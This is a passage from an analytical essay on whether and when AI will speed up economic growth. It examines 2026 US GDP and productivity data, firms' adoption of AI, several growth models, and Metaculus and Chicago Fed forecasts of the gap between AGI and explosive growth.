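Some of the boom also displaces other activity. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that real spending on other equipment has barely risen in two years. It also reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, so part of the growth in AI spending comes from higher prices. It argues that the boom has also raised consumption, because households have been spending their gains from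 AI shares, but those gains could reverse.

### Telling a faster trend from a good year

Growth varies so much from year to year that a modest rise in the trend takes a long time to show. A common test compares average growth since some date with the old trend, and counts the difference as real if it is larger than two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in twenty. If annual growth has a standard deviation of s points, its average over n years has a standard error of s/√n. A rise of x points therefore reaches two standard errors after

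n = (2s/x)² years.

In official figures, annual American GDP growth had a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points from 1948 to 2024 and about 1.7 from 1985 to 2024, when recessions were rarer. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 1-point rise in growth takes 16 years to detect, a 2-point rise takes 4 years and a 3-point rise takes about 2.

MIT Stone Center has converted several forecasts of AI's effect on total factor productivity into annual rates, which the table includes.

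| Rise in annual growth | Forecast with about this effect | Years to detect, s = 2 | s = 2.3 | s = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | Acemoglu | 3,300 | 4,300 | 2,400 |
| 0.51 points | Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 62 | 81 | 44 |
| 0.68 points | Aghion and Bunel | 35 | 46 | 25 |
| 1 point | | 16 | 21 | 12 |
| 2 points | | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 2.1 points | Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 3.6 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
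| 3 points | | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

AI would raise GDP by more than it raises productivity, because firms would also add capital. This could cut the time needed to detect the forecast effects in GDP by more than half, but Acemoglu's effect would still be undetectable. The extreme scenario's gains come mostly in its last two years, and they would stand out sooner than the scenario's average suggests.

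The formula makes several simplifications, most of which shorten the wait. It assumes that:

- **The old trend is known exactly.** If a forecaster has to estimate it from the previous 20 years, detecting a 1-point rise with s = 2 takes 80 years instead of 16.
- **An even chance of detection is enough.** After n years, luck will still hide a real rise half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes about twice as long.
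- **The whole rise comes at once, on a known date.** A gradual rise takes longer to show, and a forecaster who tries many starting dates will find some false alarms.
- **Each year is independent of the last.** Recessions and recoveries can spread over several years, so a run of good years carries less information than the formula assumes.

Quarterly figures don't help much in detecting small changes in trend growth, because average growth over a period depends only on GDP at the start and at the end. A rise in the trend from 2 to 10 percent, however, would be clear after the first full year. Growth of 10 or 30 percent would therefore be easy to recognise once it arrived, but there would be little warning in the GDP data beforehand.

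### American output and productivity

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the BEA's latest estimate in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This was the fastest growth in three years, and business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the quarter, spending on information processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4 percent.

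U.S. GDP growth was ordinary over the four quarters through the third quarter of 2026. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, then 2.5, 2.2 and 4.3 percent in the first three quarters of 2026. These rates average 2.3 percent, below the 3.1 percent average since 1947 reported in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) reports an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

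These numbers will change. The BEA first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3, with about a third of the increase coming from a lower estimate of inflation. It also raised its second-quarter figure from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). It lowered its figure for the last quarter of 2025 from 1.4 to 0.7 and then 0.5 percent, according to The Standard's *US fourth quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5pc rate*, and the figure is now 0.2.

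Productivity is a better place than GDP to look for AI's effects, since it leaves out growth from people working more hours. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, by official figures, output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter and was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The BEA has since raised its GDP estimate, so the third-quarter productivity figure will probably be revised up too.

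Productivity growth of 2.2 percent would have been normal for most of the post-war period. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007. The 0.7-point improvement since 2019 is also only about one standard error, if productivity varies as much from year to year as GDP has since 1985. Nearly three of the seven years since then came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

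Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on evidence up to June, conclude that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They attribute most of the recent improvement to factors that predate generative AI. They find much clearer effects on investment and on the prices of memory chips and software, which have risen enough to raise headline inflation. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

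Imas is more confident that the gains have begun. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a post he updates as evidence arrives, he first wrote that the gains measured in individual workers had not yet reached the national figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that they were starting to appear there. Later revisions to GDP have gone in both directions, and the staff paper's explanation fits the timing better, but a real contribution of a few tenths of a point a year would be consistent with both views.

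Comparing industries can give an earlier signal than national totals, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects many industries at once. Soto and colleagues sort industries by how much of their work AI could help with. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but it already did before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. Output is also hardest to measure in these industries.

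### How much firms use AI

The size of the effect depends on how many firms use AI and for how much of their work. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share that had at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. Gowder, summarising the note, adds that over 20 percent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and that the Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so earlier rates are not directly comparable.

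Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69 percent of businesses said they used AI. The difference is probably due in part to the many very small firms in the Census survey, which use AI less often.

Neither number measures how much work AI does. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had raised productivity more than their firms' measured results showed. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher sales, with less from cutting costs. That matters for the growth models because much of their growth comes from workers whom AI frees for other tasks.

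By a rough calculation, AI should add little to measured GDP growth at this stage. If a fifth of the economy's firms use AI for a tenth of their work and save a quarter of the cost of that work, the gain is 0.5 percent of output, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year over three years. Using the 69 percent figure for the share of firms instead gives 0.6 points a year, which would still take decades to detect.

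Speeding up one task can also raise a firm's output by a smaller percentage. Soto and colleagues point out that experiments typically measure how fast people do one task, such as writing code, while other steps can limit the whole firm's output. Suppose writing code is half the cost of a software release and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and the other steps is 0.3. A company that writes twice as much code without expanding the other steps can then release only about 25 percent more software.

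### What the models imply for 2026

Most of the growth models in the earlier sections imply that American growth should still be close to normal at the end of 2026.

| Model | Growth it implies for about now | Do the late 2026 figures count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | Rising steeply, with world growth of 23% in 2027 | Yes, though investment is also far below the model's path |
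| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Close to normal | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Up to about 1.7% of extra output in the second half of 2026 | Hardly |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | About 2% per person | No |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern from 2020 | About 5% per person | Yes |
| AI research runs ahead of the economy | Close to normal until around AGI | No |
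| Slow adoption | Close to normal | No |

The extreme and modest scenarios are hard to distinguish by GDP in late 2026, although they are far apart by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all human work roughly doubles in the second half of 2026, to about 3 percent. If each extra point adds as much to GDP as it does by 2030, output rises by about 1.7 percent over the half-year. In the modest scenario, it rises by at most 0.2 percent. The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the usual variation in a single year.

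Jones and Tonetti's fast case has income per person growing by 4.2 percent a year from 2020 and accelerating after that. Actual productivity has grown about 2 percentage points a year more slowly for almost seven years, a gap of more than two standard errors. The figures therefore rule out the possibility that the whole economy started to behave like the computer industry in 2020. That change could still start in 2027, which the data can't test yet. Jones and Tonetti describe the acceleration in their model as "remarkably slow", and the different endings of their historical pattern look alike for most of this century.

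GATE's default forecast also looks wrong, but real investors spend only a small fraction of what the planner in the model would. Growth near trend in 2026 is therefore evidence more about how investors behave than about how automation affects output.

One ordinary year of growth does little to distinguish between the remaining models. If one model implies growth of 2 percent this year, another implies 3 percent, and a forecaster considers them equally likely, actual growth of 2.3 percent raises the probability of the first model from 50 to only 52 percent, given a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. If the second model implied 4 percent, the probability of the first would rise to 62 percent. If the second implied 10 percent, the forecaster could discard it.

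Normal growth doesn't support the view that AI research will speed up before the economy does either, because growth would also be normal now if AGI were decades away. Distinguishing between these views requires evidence about AI research itself, such as the share of it that AI does without help.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity between the industries most and least exposed to AI. If AI raised national productivity growth by 1 point and the whole gain came from industries that make up a third of the economy, productivity in those industries would grow 3 points faster. If the data were equally noisy, that rise would take about 2 years to detect, compared with 16 for the national rise. Single industries are noisier than the whole economy, so the real advantage would be smaller, but the gap would probably still be detectable years before a faster trend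 in GDP.

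## The sign and size of the gap

A forecaster can turn an AGI date into a growth date in five steps:

1. Decide which tasks AGI has to cover, which growth rate counts as an acceleration, and whose GDP to measure.
2. Choose a path over time for the share of tasks that AI can do.
3. Use a growth model to find when that path pushes growth past the threshold.
4. Add the time firms need to put AI to use, unless the model already allows for it.
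5. Subtract the AGI date from the growth date.

Choosing a measure of growth can raise new questions for statisticians. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses GDP per person, and the parties agreed to count only humans in case official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

### A ten-year transition

Suppose that AI can do 10 percent of economically useful tasks at the start of 2027, and that this share rises evenly to 100 percent by the start of 2037. In GATE's default simulations, Epoch AI found growth of more than 20 percent once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and more than 30 percent once it could do 50 to 70 percent. AI would reach a 30 percent share in early 2029, 50 percent in mid-2031 and 70 percent in late 2033. Growth of more than 20 percent would therefore come about eight years before full automation, and growth of more than 30 percent three to six years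 before it.

With GATE's three frictions switched on, growth is 12 percent in spring 2030, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. It reaches 30 percent at about the same time as full automation.

GATE doesn't include a date for AGI in the cognitive sense. If cognitive work makes up 60 percent of all tasks, close to the share of American workers in cognitive occupations, and AI learns all of it before any other tasks, AGI arrives in mid-2032 in the model. A minus sign in the table means that growth speeds up before AGI arrives.

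| Growth rate | Share of tasks AI can do | Date | Years from AGI (mid-2032) | Years from full automation (2037) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, default settings | 30% | Early 2029 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| 30%, default settings | 50–70% | Mid-2031 to late 2033 | −1.1 to +1.1 | −5.6 to −3.3 |
| 12%, with frictions | 40% | Spring 2030 | −2.2 | −6.7 |
| 30%, with frictions | About 100% | About 2037 | +4.4 | About 0 |

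The dates assume that firms use AI almost as soon as it can help. If firms instead take five years to adopt it, which is near the low end of the earlier range for cognitive work, growth reaches each rate five years later. Growth of 20 percent then comes nearly two years after AGI instead of three years before it, and growth of 30 percent comes four to nine years after AGI. Growth of 20 percent still comes about three years before full automation.

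### The pace behind GATE's numbers

GATE's pairs of shares and growth rates hold only for the very fast automation that its planner funds. If the transition in the example took twenty years instead of ten, using the same pairs would place 20 percent growth almost 16 years before full automation, even though machines would be taking over work half as fast.

A rule that includes the pace avoids this. As in the earlier sections, if workers move to the remaining tasks and investors supply all the machines that firms want, growth from automation is roughly h/(1 − σ). Here h is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. On an even path with t years left until full automation, h is 1/t. With eight years left, for example, machines take over an eighth of the remaining work in the next year. Growth therefore passes a threshold g when

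t = 1 / ((1 − σ) × g)

where g is the continuous growth rate, which is 0.18 for growth of 20 percent a year. If displaced workers stay out of the remaining tasks, σ replaces the 1 in the numerator. The length of the whole transition doesn't appear in the formula, so growth passes the threshold the same number of years before full automation whether the transition takes twenty years or forty.

| Growth threshold | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.6, workers stay put | σ = 0.6, workers move |
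|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 years before | 15 | 16 | 26 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

If the transition is shorter than the time in the table, growth passes the threshold as soon as the transition begins. The real times would usually be shorter than those in the table, because investors can't add machines without limit.

An even path also favours early growth because it reaches 100 percent on a fixed date. In the last few years, machines take over a rapidly rising fraction of the remaining work, so growth passes every threshold before the end. If machines instead took over 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would stay near 16 percent, with σ at 0.3 and workers moving. It would pass 10 percent at once but never reach 30 percent, and automation would never be complete. A forecaster who picks a straight line for convenience therefore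 also assumes that growth comes before full automation, apart from any delay in adoption.

### Cognitive work or every task

In Jones and Tonetti's model, where tasks not yet automated hold output back, whether growth speeds up before or after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If the whole American economy starts to follow their computer-industry pattern in 2027, GDP growth passes 10 percent around 2046 and, on a smooth curve through their published growth rates, 30 percent around 2060. Income in the simulation becomes infinite in the mid-2060s.

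If half of the remaining human tasks are cognitive and machines learn those first, that would take about 17 years at a constant 4 percent a year, as calculated earlier. The pace rises, so it takes somewhat less. AGI then arrives between about 2041 and 2044, two to five years before growth reaches 10 percent and more than fifteen years before it reaches 30 percent.

If AGI is defined as AI that can do every task, it arrives in the mid-2060s at the earliest. Growth reaches 10 percent about 20 years before that and 30 percent about 5 years before. The economy is the same in both cases, and only the definition of AGI differs. If people always keep some essential tasks, AGI by this wider definition never arrives, so there is no gap to measure.

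The cognitive case also depends on the order in which machines learn tasks. If a few cognitive tasks, such as persuading a frightened patient to accept treatment, were among the last that machines learned, AGI would come later than 2044 and 10 percent growth could come first.

### Signs across the models

The next table gives the approximate gap in years for each model. The GATE rows use the ten-year path above. Their 10 percent columns use the lowest growth rate that Epoch AI published for each version, so growth would pass 10 percent somewhat earlier than shown. That rate is 20 percent for the default settings and 12 percent with frictions. A dash means the model gives no date for one of the two events.

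| Model | 10% growth, AGI = all cognitive work | 30% growth, AGI = all cognitive work | 10% growth, AGI = every task | 30% growth, AGI = every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | −3 | −1 to +1 | −8 | −6 to −3 |
| GATE, with frictions | −2 | +4 | −7 | 0 |
| GATE, with frictions and a five-year adoption delay | +3 | +9 | −2 | +5 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | About −3 | Not reached by 2030 | — | — |
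| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern from 2027 | +2 to +5 | More than +15 | About −20 | About −5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Not this century | Not this century | Not this century | Not this century |
| Five-year AI transition with a five-year adoption delay, σ = 0.3 | +2 | Never | — | — |
| Davidson and colleagues, if AI that automates software research counts as AGI | 0 to +6 | 0 to +6 | — | — |

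Explosive growth never comes more than about a year before AGI in the cognitive sense in these models. In the 10 percent column, growth comes before AGI in some cases and after it in others, depending mostly on the speed of adoption. AI learns cognitive work within a few years in both Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and the five-year transition. But firms in the extreme scenario put it to use almost at once, so growth comes about three years before AGI, rather than two years after it as in the five-year transition.

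### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

A Metaculus question asks how many years before or after AGI world GDP will first be 25 percent higher than in every previous year. In a copy from July 2026, the median answer of 69 forecasters was 3.35 years. The question's title doesn't make clear whether a positive number means that growth comes before or after AGI. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Metaculus essay from a 2022 contest, treats positive numbers as growth after AGI and notes that the question assumes both events happen.

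The dates support this reading. In late October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036. If growth of 25 percent came 3.35 years before that median date, it would arrive in mid-2027, which hardly anyone expects.

According to the forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a single system must do four things to count as AGI in these Metaculus questions: pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score at least 90 percent on average in a broad knowledge test, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems. A system could meet these criteria and still be unable to do most office jobs, so the gap from AGI as defined here should be shorter than the gap from AGI as Metaculus defines it.

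Forecasters are very uncertain about the gap. In an early 2025 copy of the Metaculus question, the middle half of the forecast runs from growth speeding up 1.9 years before AGI to 14.8 years after. The forecast gives about a one-third chance that growth speeds up first, including about a 5 percent chance that it does so more than 50 years before AGI. It gives about a 6 percent chance that growth speeds up more than 50 years after AGI.

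Adding 3.35 years to November 2030 gives early 2034 for the first year of 25 percent growth. But Metaculus forecasters give a much later date when asked directly about fast growth. In a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), the median of 114 forecasters for the first year of 30 percent growth is January 2055. In a copy from early 2026, shown beside a related question by Aldred and Barnett (2023), the median is October 2059. The slightly higher threshold can't explain a difference of more than twenty years.

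Most of the difference comes from the chance that growth never speeds up that much. In an October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), 174 forecasters put the chance of 30 percent growth in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives at 58 percent. The 2022 essay multiplies this kind of figure by the chance of AGI by a given date. With current figures, a 75 percent chance of AGI by October 2036 times 58 percent gives a 44 percent chance of 30 percent growth by late 2051. Later arrival dates for AGI would add to this, so the chance should reach 50 percent some time in the 2050s, which matches the direct forecasts.

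The forecasts for the years just after AGI fit less well. In October 2026, 35 forecasters on Metaculus expected world growth of 7.4 percent five years after AGI, with the middle half of forecasts between 3.4 and 11.6 percent. Other small questions give similar figures. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the real world GDP* (2020) is $166 trillion for output in the year of AGI. For five years after AGI, forecasters expect output per person of $25,700 and a population of 8.79 billion, or $226 trillion in total. That is growth of 6.4 percent a year, if the questions use comparable dollars. If one of those five years had 25 percent growth, the other four would average only about 2 percent.

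The conflict remains even if growth might never accelerate. In October 2025 the upper quartile for growth five years after AGI was 19 percent, so forecasters saw less than one chance in four of growth above 25 percent at that point. Slightly over half of the distribution for the gap lay below five years, so if growth stays high once it takes off, the chance that it ever takes off is at most about 46 percent. But about a quarter of the same distribution lay beyond 15 years, so a 58 percent chance of fast growth within 15 years requires at least a 76 percent chance that it ever happens.

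These groups are small, the questions define human-level AI differently, and many people may not have updated their answers. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, another essay from the 2022 contest, found a similar conflict, with forecast dates for AGI and for faster growth half a century apart. It suggests that people who answer economic questions may not think about AI timelines at all.

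Forecasts differ even between two questions about the same event, a year of 30 percent economic growth. In December 2024, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, about a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan, put the chance of such a year before 2043 at only 16 percent. Forecasters asked when the first such year would come put the chance that it would happen by the end of 2035 at 25 percent.

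The forecast of 2055 and the 58 percent chance deserve more weight than the others because they come from larger groups and agree with each other. They also suggest that growth would jump rather than rise gradually. In a June 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020), the median date is December 2052, only two years before the median for a year of 30 percent growth. On these figures, the gap would be nearly the same whichever growth threshold is used.

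### The Chicago Fed survey

Economists expect much less growth than Metaculus forecasters do, even if AI advances very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of five groups conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents were paid and spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

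Respondents first divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it does nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18 percent.

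The respondents then forecast average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods, first without assuming any scenario and then for each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts, with the AI company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

| Group | 2025–2029, no scenario assumed | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, no scenario assumed | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
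|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario comes close to AGI and adds substantial physical work. If it counts as AGI, the median economist expects that 15 to 19 years after AGI arrives, growth will still be below even 5 percent. Only the AI experts expect growth above 5 percent by then. The median economist puts the 90th percentile of growth at 7 percent and the median AI expert puts it at 9.3 percent, so the typical member of either group sees a less than 1 in 10 chance of growth reaching 10 percent.

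The survey can't rule out an earlier burst of growth. Respondents forecast growth for the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050, and several of the models above put the fastest growth between those periods. An economy that grew by 12 percent a year in the mid-2030s and had slowed to 3.5 percent by 2045 would match the economists' answers. But they probably weren't expecting a burst, since many cited slow adoption, historical growth rates and infrastructure shortages as reasons for their forecasts.

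Twenty years of growth one percentage point above the economists' ordinary forecast would leave output 21 percent higher. That is close to the 19 percent static gain from free cognitive work with σ at 0.3 and no movement of workers or capital. But machines in the rapid scenario also do much of the physical work, so the economists must expect firms to leave most of AI's abilities unused for a long time, σ to be very low, or both.

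Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about growth comes from different views about the economic effects of very capable AI, rather than different views of AI progress. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that economists mostly agree about the effects and disagree about whether such AI will arrive. The survey doesn't settle the question, because its scenarios specify what AI can do but not how much of it firms use. Two people who disagree only about the speed of adoption would therefore count as disagreeing about economic effects. People can disagree about how fast machines will take over work because they expect different AI progress or different economic effects.

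Only 3 percent of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who did not, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and region, which changed the results little. Few of these economists were well known, but there is no obvious reason why economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI would expect less growth from AI than other economists do.

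### Errors in conversion

Subtracting the median AGI date from the median fast-growth date does not necessarily give the median gap between them. Suppose three futures are equally likely. AGI arrives in 2030 and fast growth in 2042 in the first, in 2034 and 2035 in the second, and in 2050 and 2052 in the third. The median dates are 2034 for AGI and 2042 for fast growth, which are eight years apart. But the gaps in the three futures are twelve years, one year and two years, so the median gap is two years.

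*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* reports that the median dates for weakly general AI and general AI were 57 months apart, but the median forecast for the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence was only 26 months. A commenter on the post explained that the two numbers need not match even if every forecaster is consistent. In October 2026, the median dates are 38 months apart, and the median answer to the direct question is 28 months. Superintelligence should take longer to reach than general AI, so inconsistent beliefs or different groups of forecasters must explain part of the difference.

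Adding a gap to an AGI date also ignores the chance that growth never crosses the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk is an extreme example. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, but only a 2.75 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year by then. The experts' medians were 85 and 19 percent. Even if only AGI could cause such growth, these figures would imply that the chance of it happening by 2100, given AGI, is about 4 percent for the superforecasters and 22 percent for the experts. Neither group's median date for such growth falls before 2100, so adding any number of years to their AGI dates would give the wrong answer.

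These forecasts are from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and such answers can be careless. In a follow-up survey, both groups' median chance of growth above 15 percent was lower by 2100 than by 2070, although an event can't be less likely to happen by a later date. The superforecasters' median was 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100, and the experts' was 16 percent and 10 percent.

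Another error is to use the same gap for every AGI date, although an early AGI leaves firms less time to adopt the systems that came before it. In the earlier example with a five-year adoption delay, growth passed 5 percent in the year of AGI when the transition took 5 years, but 11 years before AGI when it took 20. On Metaculus, the median AGI date moved from 2055 in February 2022 to 2030 in October 2026, but the median gap barely changed, from 3.6 years to 3.35. Many forecasters may be assuming a gap of a few years whatever the AGI date.

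Their forecasts of growth after AGI have changed more. In the June 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024), the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI was 9.4 percent. It fell to 7.6 percent by November 2025 and 7.4 percent by October 2026. The upper quartile fell from 23 to 12 percent. An earlier AGI that leaves less time for adoption would produce this pattern, but with about 35 forecasters, a few people changing their minds could too.

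A forecaster can also count the same bottleneck twice. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario already assumes that in 2030 firms use AI for only 60 percent of the work it can do. Adding a five-year adoption delay would move the first year of 10 percent growth from 2029 to 2034 and change the gap from minus three years to plus two, but it would count slow adoption twice. The growth forecasts in the Chicago Fed survey also account for adoption, since Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay the use of AI. The delay in building robots belongs in the gap if AGI is defined by cognitive work alone. If the definition covers every task and the AGI date already allows time to build the robots, adding the delay again would put faster growth years too late.

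To avoid these errors, a conversion has to give each possible AGI date its own gap and its own chance of fast growth. The numbers below are invented and use a threshold of 10 percent growth.

| AGI date | Chance of this date | Chance that growth ever passes 10% | Gap | Growth date | Chance of AGI then and fast growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 70% | +6 | 2036 | 21% | 21% |
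| 2035 | 40% | 60% | +3 | 2038 | 24% | 45% |
| 2050 | 30% | 40% | −2 | 2048 | 12% | 57% |

The median date for growth to pass 10 percent is 2048, when the cumulative probability first exceeds 50 percent. Adding the three-year gap for the median AGI date of 2035 to that date would instead give 2038. There is also a 43 percent chance that growth never passes 10 percent. If the chance of fast growth after AGI in 2050 were 15 percent instead of 40, the cumulative probability would stop at 49.5 percent, and there would be no median growth date even though the AGI forecast would be the same.
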